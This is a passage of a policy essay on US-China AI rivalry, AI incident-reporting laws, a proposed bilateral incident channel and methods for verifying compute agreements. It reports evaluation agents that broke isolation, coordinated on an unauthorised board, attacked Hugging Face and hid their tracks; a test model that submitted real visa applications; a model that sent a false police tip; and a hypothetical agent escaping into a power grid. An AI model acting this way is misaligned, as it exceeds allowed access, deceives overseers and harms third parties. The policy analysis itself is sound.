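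Officials who speak of a single race are claiming more than the public evidence supports, though that evidence doesn't rule out that China's leaders want military dominance. An article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, cited by the editors of the Kreps and colleagues collection, identifies five separate AI races between the United States and China. A country could be moving quickly in one and slowly in another.

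The two-team model helps show why exaggerating a rival's enmity matters. The leader's safety level depends on how much it thinks the other team would hate to lose. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and the other team's enmity is 0.5. A leader that knows this can choose a safety level of 0.6. If it wrongly believes the enmity is 1, it will cut its safety level to 0.3, raising the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 percent without making its victory any more certain.

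The opposite mistake, underestimating the other team's enmity, is also dangerous. If that enmity is really 1 and the leader believes it is 0.5, the leader will choose a safety level of 0.6 and the other team will overtake it with a level just below 0.3. The chance of disaster is again about 70 percent, and this time the more hostile team wins. In Jervis's historical example, British leaders who had learned from the First World War to worry about provoking an insecure rival treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

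Governments can reduce both mistakes by stating separately what they know about a rival's capabilities, what they infer about its aims and how confident they are. They also need to consider restraint as an option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did. It concluded that building was the better choice, but it left out the case in which neither country built one.

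## Reporting incidents to governments and to rival states

Governments that would never tell a rival how capable their models are may still agree to warn it about accidents. A warning covers one event, so the sender does not have to explain what it is building or why. Warnings also benefit both sides, because the sender is less likely to suffer retaliation for something it did not order and the receiver can start repairs sooner. In September 1971, eight months before they signed their first treaty limiting missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

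If a country warns a rival that its AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision) broke into a well-defended network, the rival learns that such an agent exists. But if the network belongs to the rival, its security staff may already know this. The harder problem is that a government can only report incidents it knows about, and it usually depends on companies to tell it.

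### The Hugging Face breach

According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents in one of its cyber evaluations attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation would score them.

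California's SB 53 obliges developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as one of four things:

- Theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
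- Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

State officials said that the breach did not meet this threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara. This is probably because there were no reports of deaths, injuries or damage on the scale in the definition. The breach came closest to meeting the deception clause, since investigators found that the agents had tried to cover their tracks, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. But hiding from Hugging Face is different from deceiving OpenAI, and officials would also have had to conclude that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

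OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, which under the code of practice include serious cybersecurity breaches. GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with each other. The outside investigations of this breach were voluntary and left important questions unanswered.

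Anthropic's October disclosures show a different kind of delay. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications across May and August. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Most of that delay came before the company knew of the incident, so better monitoring might have shortened it, but a legal deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would have made very little difference.

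### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, at the end of September. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said that developers must report incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated but did not specify a penalty.

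Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the White House's AI task force had formally adopted its charter. This gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who wrote the memo against Anthropic, is designing the system through which developers will warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. On 12 November he told the task force about progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The administration had not announced any reporting requirement by then.

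Officials at the same meeting also discussed legal relief, but reports differ about who would benefit. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, Shorouk News' Arabic report of a Bloomberg story, says that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies when an AI-driven attack overwhelms their defences. In the Hugging Face case, the relief described by Shorouk might have protected OpenAI, while the relief described by Geller would have protected Hugging Face.

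Developers have reason to want the first version. Hoefer observes that a candid report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also helps lead the task force. According to Shorouk News, his commission took steps toward legal action against AI companies only days after they signed the White House Accord. A company's lawyer might hesitate to send a frank account to a body that includes him.

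The most detailed federal document so far is a set of voluntary practices that the standards institute NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October. National Law Review sets out its two main definitions. In an "SI control incident", one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task or on human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action, so the agencies treat an action as instructed when the agent obeys commands that a hacker planted in a web page.

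| Rules | What a developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Serious incidents, including some that hurt nobody | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
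| Federal guidance, October 2026 | Control incidents and near-misses | None, because reporting is voluntary |

The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications both easily fit the federal definition, because a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. But developers don't have to report such an incident unless another law requires it. Those that do report are to send the details to the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, and to a new centre at the NSA. The Associated Press found that CAISSI's acting director also runs its parent institute.

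Binding federal rules would need an act of Congress. Tam's late-November survey of the law, *United States*, notes that several bipartisan bills would require incident reports but none has passed. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the Accord and set dates for hiring auditors and adopting internal controls. None of the milestones CNA reported involves telling the government about an incident.

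### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September, in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). The scenarios discussed included uncontrolled agents, use of AI by non-state groups, and cyberattacks, according to a Russian-language report, *США предложили Китаю экстренно сообщать об опасных инцидентах с ИИ* (2026). The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks.

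Xinhua's account of the New York talks announced no agreement on the mechanism, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. After the Washington summit five days later, the White House announced a channel, but Beijing did not comment at first, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments had confirmed it by the next day. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the two governments' wording.

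| 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Washington proposed a notification mechanism, and an AI dialogue would continue | The two sides held constructive talks on economic and trade issues, including AI |
| 25–26 September | The leaders agreed on a channel for AI incidents, a dialogue, and the term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a "China-US AI Dialogue", with another exchange in November |
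| 19 November | Bessent later said that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions | The two countries should coordinate more on AI safety and keep AI under human control |

Both governments have confirmed a channel and a dialogue, but neither has published a definition of an incident or named the office that would respond to one. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments to AFP whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. On the American side, Bessent said in early November that he also expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release, but the United States had still not published its own framework for such tests.

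The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November did not settle these details. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides agreed in principle to "explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation remain unclear. This is weaker than the September promise to "establish" a channel, though the newspaper's wording may simply be more careful than that of the communiqués. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes Bessent's claim about military decisions.

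Military contacts have gone further. The US and Chinese armed forces held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November and maritime safety talks in Shanghai later that month. They are also drafting a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreement about it within the US administration has slowed progress, according to *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 3 December 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

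### An agent in the other country's power grid

Suppose an American developer is testing whether an AI agent can find software flaws. The agent escapes from the test, obtains stolen passwords and reaches computers that control part of a Chinese electricity network. It has not switched anything off. The Chinese operator sees only that someone is inside the system and that the traffic comes from rented American servers. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, worries about a case like this because it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

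If an American developer's AI agent broke into critical infrastructure in China, Beijing would probably know before Washington. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure about an hour to report a serious incident to the authorities. The developer might take days to realise that the intruder was its own agent, as OpenAI did, and no federal law specifically requires it to tell Washington once it did. The first message on the channel might therefore come from Beijing, asking about the intrusion. If the agreement required governments only to report what they already knew, Washington would have nothing to send, and Chinese officials could read its silence as a sign of guilt.

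A duty to answer questions quickly would help more. The exchange might run as follows:

1. Within a few hours of the question, Washington says that it is checking with developers and cloud companies, and it asks the cloud company to cut off the traffic.
2. Within about a day, it says whether an American developer's agent is responsible and whether the agent has stopped. It lists the accounts and addresses the agent used and anything it left behind.
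3. Within weeks, it explains how the agent escaped and what the developer has changed.

The second message contains the information the grid operator needs for repairs, and it need not describe the model. The developer would have to supply most of that information, so an American official must have the developers' emergency contacts and some authority to demand an answer. Chinese officials would have reason to doubt a denial from the NSA, which will receive some of the developers' voluntary reports but also spies on foreign networks. They might find a denial from CISA, which defends civilian systems, more believable.

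A government that had ordered the intrusion would send much the same messages, so they don't prove it was an accident. The developer's records are better evidence. The federal guidance recommends keeping tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs of agents' actions, their written reasoning, and any actions the system blocked. These logs could show whether the developer gave the agent the target, an outsider hijacked it, or the agent chose the target without instructions. A forger could invent such logs, but they would have to match the grid operator's and cloud company's records.

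An operation against China would also seem less plausible if the same agent had broken into several American companies that week. Washington could disclose every route back into the network that the agent had created. This would be a costly signal of the kind Fearon describes, because an attacker would lose valuable access by doing it. The network's operator would still have to search its systems in case Washington had withheld a route.

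Most of this evidence would arrive too late for the first decisions. A Chinese commander deciding on the first night whether to retaliate would have only the early messages and the agent's behaviour. The fastest reassurance would be for the intrusion to stop when Washington said it would, which depends on whether the developer or cloud company can shut the agent down. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November California's governor released recommendations that would require developers to have verified plans for such a shutdown and let the state order one in an emergency.

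If the countries were reversed and the agent ran on a Chinese open-weight model, Beijing might have less to offer. Anyone could have been operating the agent, and the developer would have no logs to hand over.

### Silence, lies and spying

A government has the most to gain from withholding a notice when the accident stays inside its own borders. In the grid example, the victim would notice the intrusion anyway, so silence would achieve little and might make an accident look hostile. But if a model nearly escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco, the other country would probably never know. The channel is therefore likely to work better for accidents that cross borders than for near-misses, even though governments may learn more from near-misses about preventing the next accident.

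A government could also order an attack and falsely blame a rogue agent. It could do this without a channel too, but agreed rules about evidence would make the excuse harder to sustain. Nobody would believe for long that repeated attacks on military suppliers alone were accidents. But a few hours of confusion might still help a government that launched a single attack at the start of a war, so commanders could not safely drop their defences just because they had received a reassuring message.

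Intelligence agencies would study every message for what else it revealed. If China asks the United States about an intruder, the United States learns that China has detected it and roughly how long that took. Either country could also ask about an invented intrusion to see what the other revealed in its reply. Keeping notices short would limit what each side reveals, as would requiring the country that asks to first supply addresses and times the other can check. Messages would still reveal something, and a government might decide not to use the channel for an attack on a secret military network for that reason.

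Political disputes can also close a channel when it is most needed. The US and China signed an agreement on military safety at sea in 1998. Meetings under it stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. An AI channel might last longer if technical staff ran it and used it regularly. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for a "habit of talking". Regular test messages would at least show each side whether the other responds at night.

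### Getting the facts from the companies

In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 Project Syndicate column, Lee and Hedlin think mistrust is a less urgent problem for the two governments than their own companies' failure to give them the information a safety channel would carry. The United States has no federal reporting law, and its government has little capacity to test models itself.

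China's government has broad power over its technology companies and faces fewer political obstacles to new rules. But it divides oversight of AI among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the economic planning commission and other bodies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the most experienced experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's best models or inspect its internal records. An official might therefore have the authority to ask what a model did but not know which logs to request.

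Lee and Hedlin propose that the United States publish its testing framework and make it binding, or pass the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. They also want an industry body or government agency, rather than the companies themselves, to choose and pay outside auditors. They propose that China divide the work more clearly. Its internet regulator could set safety expectations and reporting procedures while technical bodies developed the tests, and companies, evaluators and agencies would all get enough computing power to run them.

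GovAI's seven proposals, aimed at the US states and the EU, deal more directly with what went wrong in July. Two would widen the duty to report to cover near-misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. With that change, California law would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Two others concern evidence. Developers would have to keep specified data, and there would be more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. This might have shortened the delay between Hugging Face discovering the attack and OpenAI learning, days later, that its agents were responsible.

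The other three cover what happens after a report. Sufficiently serious cases would get an independent investigation. Developers would have to plan repairs, follow-up checks would confirm that they had made them, and the lessons would go to the whole industry. Regulators would also test "safe harbor" arrangements, which give a company some legal protection if it reports early and candidly. The details matter because broad immunity would leave victims such as Hugging Face without a remedy. A reasonable start would be to protect the contents of a prompt report but leave the company liable for the damage.

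Washington and Beijing could open a channel before finishing these reforms, though Lee and Hedlin are right that governments cannot share facts they don't have. The Chinese grid operator's question would be useful on the channel's first day, and an American official with a list of developers' emergency phone numbers could begin to answer it. The reforms would matter more later, when Beijing asked for logs and Washington needed a legal way to get them.

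## Checking a rival's claims without exposing secrets

If a runaway American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid and Washington said that the agent had stopped, the grid's engineers could check by watching their own network. Watching that network would not help China check a claim that no American company was training a model above an agreed size. Someone would have to examine American data centres, which also hold secrets the United States wants to keep from China, including model weights, customers' data and sometimes military work.

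*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to limiting weapons is that inspectors checking for cheating would also learn things that could help a rival in a war or an arms race. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state could end its rival's fear by letting it inspect whatever it liked, if it did not also have to protect this other information.

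### How a technology falls out of range

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might secretly build a weapon while another monitors it. For an agreement between them to hold, monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it (the transparency requirement). It also must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learned than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

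Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, secret cheating does not pay if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the monitoring state notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the reward for keeping the agreement, *G* is what a cheating state gains from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, because the monitoring state withdraws the reward if it catches the other state cheating or discovers the finished weapon.

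Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 0.1. Monitoring then has to catch at least a third of unfinished efforts. If the weapon becomes quicker to build, so that *λ* rises to 0.2, monitoring has to catch 88 percent. Suppose also that any inspection thorough enough to catch more than 60 percent would expose weaknesses that the monitoring state could not resist exploiting. An agreement is then possible when *λ* is 0.1, with monitoring that catches between 33 and 60 percent, but impossible when *λ* is 0.2, because the required 88 percent is above the limit. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

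According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed that the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. Officials' statements are an important part of the evidence, and an official who disliked an agreement for other reasons might have used fear of spying as an excuse. Still, what states did and didn't limit fits the theory well.

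### Where AI falls

The trade-off between verification and secrecy is worst for things that are small, quick to make, similar to civilian goods and close to other secrets. A cluster of 100,000 chips is large and slow to build, but the same chips can serve ordinary customers, and the secrets are on the machines that inspectors would want to examine.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so integrated, and often so alike, that monitoring would have to reach deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Their earlier *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes the underlying dilemma for states, which want to limit costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses.

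Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful because they judge each type of agreement separately. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common goal. They think rules about what data centres compute can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate verification as "very limited" now and only "limited" after the same effort. Data centres are easier to verify because they stay in one place, where both sides can install equipment, whereas drones move around and contain many military secrets. By this reasoning, the human involvement in military decisions that Bessent described would be among the hardest promises to verify, and a limit on training runs would be considerably easier.

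These views conflict less than they seem to, because the dead zone applies to AI with existing tools, while Harack and colleagues describe tools that engineers might build. AI could leave the dead zone if those tools revealed whether a state was complying and very little else.

### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four questions: whether the declared work happened as the owner says, whether the models, data and code involved comply with the rules, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether there are hidden data centres. A cheater would exploit whichever of these inspectors were worst at checking.

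Verification would start with each state declaring its data centres, its chips and their owners. The other state could compare this declaration with production records. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, so inspectors could in principle follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024) think tracking chips this way is more reliable than searching for secret data centres (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*).

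Tracking new chips doesn't locate the ones already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of the world total to specific buildings, though it searched only large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would put a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but the limit is too high to be reassuring.

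Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 gives off about 10 MW of heat. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles what a hospital or hotel might use, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which a classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but a state could also disguise its equipment.

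Electricity records show large, steady loads, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories have those too. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other computing such as a climate simulation, and that nobody has published a false-positive rate for detecting training this way. Classifiers that also use network and chip data have identified training with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested them on owners trying to fool them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) covers a finer measurement, the current that individual chips draw. It cites recordings of training runs hidden inside declared work for customers, a tactic a dishonest state might try.

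On-site inspectors can count a data centre's chips, identify their types and install cameras to show whether any are removed. This requires no new technology, but it needs the host's permission, and the inspectors may learn the site's layout, suppliers and weak points. A government that feared sabotage of its data centres would have good reason to object.

### Finding out what the chips did

An inspector who has counted the chips still doesn't know what they computed. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early and influential way to find out:

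1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The inspector receives only a hash, a short code that identifies the snapshot without revealing it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, and the developer has to match their snapshots to a transcript.
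4. In a secure setting, the two sides repeat parts of the training to see whether the transcript really leads to the snapshot.

Random sampling makes inspection practical. Suppose 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips took part in a forbidden run, and each still has a snapshot that would reveal the run. Inspecting 300 randomly chosen chips gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 1,000, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. If 10,000 chips took part, 29 inspections would give the same chance.

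Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the security features his scheme required. The scheme would also not detect small training runs and could not stop anyone from copying a forbidden model once it existed. He presented the scheme as a set of engineering problems for others to solve.

An honest repetition of the training may not match the original exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a check for commercial customers that divides training into blocks. Hashes show whether anyone has altered the recorded data, and the recalculated numbers must agree with the originals within a set tolerance. A state has far more resources for forgery than a cloud company, and might, for example, prepare false training data that leads to the right model snapshot.

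Even a perfect repetition of the declared work proves only that the work happened. To show that the chips did nothing else, the owner has to account for all their working time. A device that records the traffic on a data centre's cables would help. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for one that both sides could trust.

Limiting the traffic might be simpler than analysing it. Training a large model requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering a chatbot's users requires very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. The site could still answer customers' questions efficiently but would be poorly suited to training a frontier model, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

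### Tests that neither side can read

Harack and colleagues describe a way for a state to test a rival's model without seeing it. It relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short code calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file, but it shows later whether someone has substituted another. The check would work as follows:

1. Trusted hardware makes commitments for the models, code and data that a data centre uses, and the other state receives them.
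2. The owner later sends the actual files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard.
3. The neutral centre recalculates the commitments to confirm that these are the same files.
4. It runs the other state's tests on them. The owner can't read the tests, and the other state can't read the files.
5. Only the result leaves the building, such as whether a training run exceeded the agreed size.

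If this worked perfectly, it would largely remove the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The weak point is the trusted hardware in the first step. Some leading chips already have security features that could make the commitments, but nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China might therefore suspect a hidden function in an Nvidia chip, and the United States might suspect one in a Huawei chip. A separate device on the network cables could use older, simpler chips that the two countries tested or even made together. Ansari argues that such equipment must reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, but need not be unbreakable.

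People are another source of information. A large secret project needs many engineers and technicians, and a protected whistleblower programme would let any of them report a violation privately to the inspectors, who would not need access to the files. But such a programme works badly if the project is small, the staff are loyal or the government can punish their families.

| Method | How a state might defeat it | Readiness |
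|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip tracking | Leave out old or smuggled chips | The supply chain is concentrated enough to monitor now, according to Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Satellites | Use small sites or disguise the cooling | Usable now for sites above about 10 MW |
| Power records | Hide among other steady users of electricity | Usable now for rough detection, according to Ansari |
| On-site inspection | Move the work to an undeclared site | Usable now, if the host agrees |
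| New metering on chips | Tamper with the chip or its software | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread, in an estimate that Ansari cites |
| Repeating declared training | Forge the data or code | Needs a trusted computing site and better tests for forgery |
| Network devices | Bypass the device or hide a flaw in it | Perhaps several months of focused work, according to Harack and colleagues |
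| Whistleblowers | Use few, loyal staff | Nearly ready, but of uncertain effectiveness, according to Baker and colleagues |

The estimate of several months for network devices needs particular caution because, although engineers may be able to build and install one that quickly, a government would not rely on it until its own experts had tried hard to break it. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until there is much more research. They propose using several independent methods, so that a cheat has to defeat all of them. For the next few years, any agreement would have to depend mostly on inspectors, satellites, spies and whistleblowers.

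### A site that draws too much power

Suppose a country declares a site with 100,000 AI chips. If each chip uses about 1.5 kW, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site should draw about 150 MW at full load. If the site's power meter instead shows 300 MW, that is enough power for about 200,000 chips.

A reading of 300 MW at a site declared to have 100,000 chips would be suspicious, but it would not prove cheating. The figures in Koopmanschap and Barten imply about 1 kW per H100-equivalent chip, so 300 MW could supply 300,000 of them. But the declaration would be true if the site had 100,000 newer chips that used 3 kW each. Inspectors would have to visit the site to find out. A reading of 150 MW would not prove the declaration true, because the building could hold another 100,000 chips that were switched off.

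Now suppose that inspectors confirm the 100,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the peak rate of an H100 in a common training format, and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the site performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

This total of 3 × 10²⁶ operations is about thirty times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and three times California's threshold for a frontier model. If the owner declares one training run of 10²⁶ operations and says the other chips were serving customers, the inspectors have to account for the remaining 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

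Small errors matter at this scale. An unexplained 5 percent would be about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the EU's threshold. An owner whose chips achieved 40 percent of their peak rate, but who told inspectors 30 percent, could hide about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to estimate the achievable rate for a given task.

How much this matters depends on the limit in the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Two other proposals that they compare set the limit at 10²⁷. At the same speed per chip, hidden sites of different sizes would reach these limits in the following times:

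| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A site with 1,000 chips, which a satellite would probably miss, could break the strictest limit in a month. Breaking the loosest limit within a year would take nearly 80,000 chips, which would be hard to hide. The draft treaty would therefore monitor clusters as small as 16 H100 chips and require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check adequately. A stricter limit gives a wider safety margin but requires far more intrusive monitoring.

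None of these calculations shows what the work is for. Shavit noted that a beneficial training run and a criminal one may differ only in their code and data, so inspectors would have to examine those or test the finished model. Even then, they would not learn why a government wanted the model, who would be allowed to use it or what would persuade the government to stop.

### What older agreements achieved

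New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, came into force in 2011. The two countries exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when they moved missiles, and could each make up to 18 inspections a year. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. The host country could cover its warheads so inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

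Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. The two countries extended the treaty for five years in 2021, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts, but Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The extension ran out in February 2026. The exchanges worked well for almost a decade, but they depended on the political relationship between the two countries and could not keep it from deteriorating.

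A missile is also much easier to count than a computation. It has one main purpose, and a country can't quickly copy it to another base. The covers are a good precedent for tests that hide a model's weights, but an inspector who counted covered chips would not learn what the chips had computed.

The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory and share the pictures. Members made more than 1,500 flights after it took effect in 2002. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* includes it among several abandoned treaties that had made East-West competition more predictable. Similar flights over data centres would let countries without good satellites check declarations of large sites. The cameras would record new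 chillers and power lines, but nothing inside the building.

Biological weapons control is the least encouraging precedent and probably the closest. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations about matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but nobody had the right to inspect. No more than half of the members filed a declaration in any year until the early 2020s. The Soviet Union filed declarations while running a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992.

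In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they would endanger national security and companies' confidential information. American AI developers could make the same complaint. But frontier AI training is easier to check than bioweapons work, because it still needs large numbers of specialised chips, while a weapons laboratory can be small and use common equipment. Low participation also matters less for AI, because accurate declarations from the United States and China would cover a large share of the world's frontier computing even if most other countries filed nothing.

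Writers on AI most often look to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares each of the agency's methods with a possible counterpart for AI. Like AI chips, the centrifuges that enrich uranium have both peaceful and dangerous uses, since they can supply power stations or bombs. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but a chip keeps no physical trace of its past calculations, and Shavit's snapshots are meant to create one.

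### Measures that need less checking

Rivals could begin by exchanging information that the sender would gain little by lying about or that the recipient could easily check. Harack and colleagues think that states could already share knowledge of AI risks in a verifiable way, provided the sender accepts that the recipient might misuse it. If China gave the United States a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its developer, American researchers could test it on their own models without having to trust China, though they might wonder what China had left out.

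The two governments could also announce large training runs in advance. Washington and Moscow have had an agreement since 1988 to notify each other before test launches of long-range missiles, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. Shavit mentions reports on large training runs as a possible confidence-building measure. A training run isn't visible in the way a missile launch is, so a state could more easily leave one out. A government could still use an announcement to explain a new data centre before the rival's analysts assumed it was a threat.

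A joint practice inspection would involve no real secrets. American and Chinese engineers could fill a small data centre with worthless test models, install the proposed monitoring devices and take turns trying to cheat. The exercise would show each government which devices fail before anything important depends on them. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and adversarial tests, though not for this exercise.

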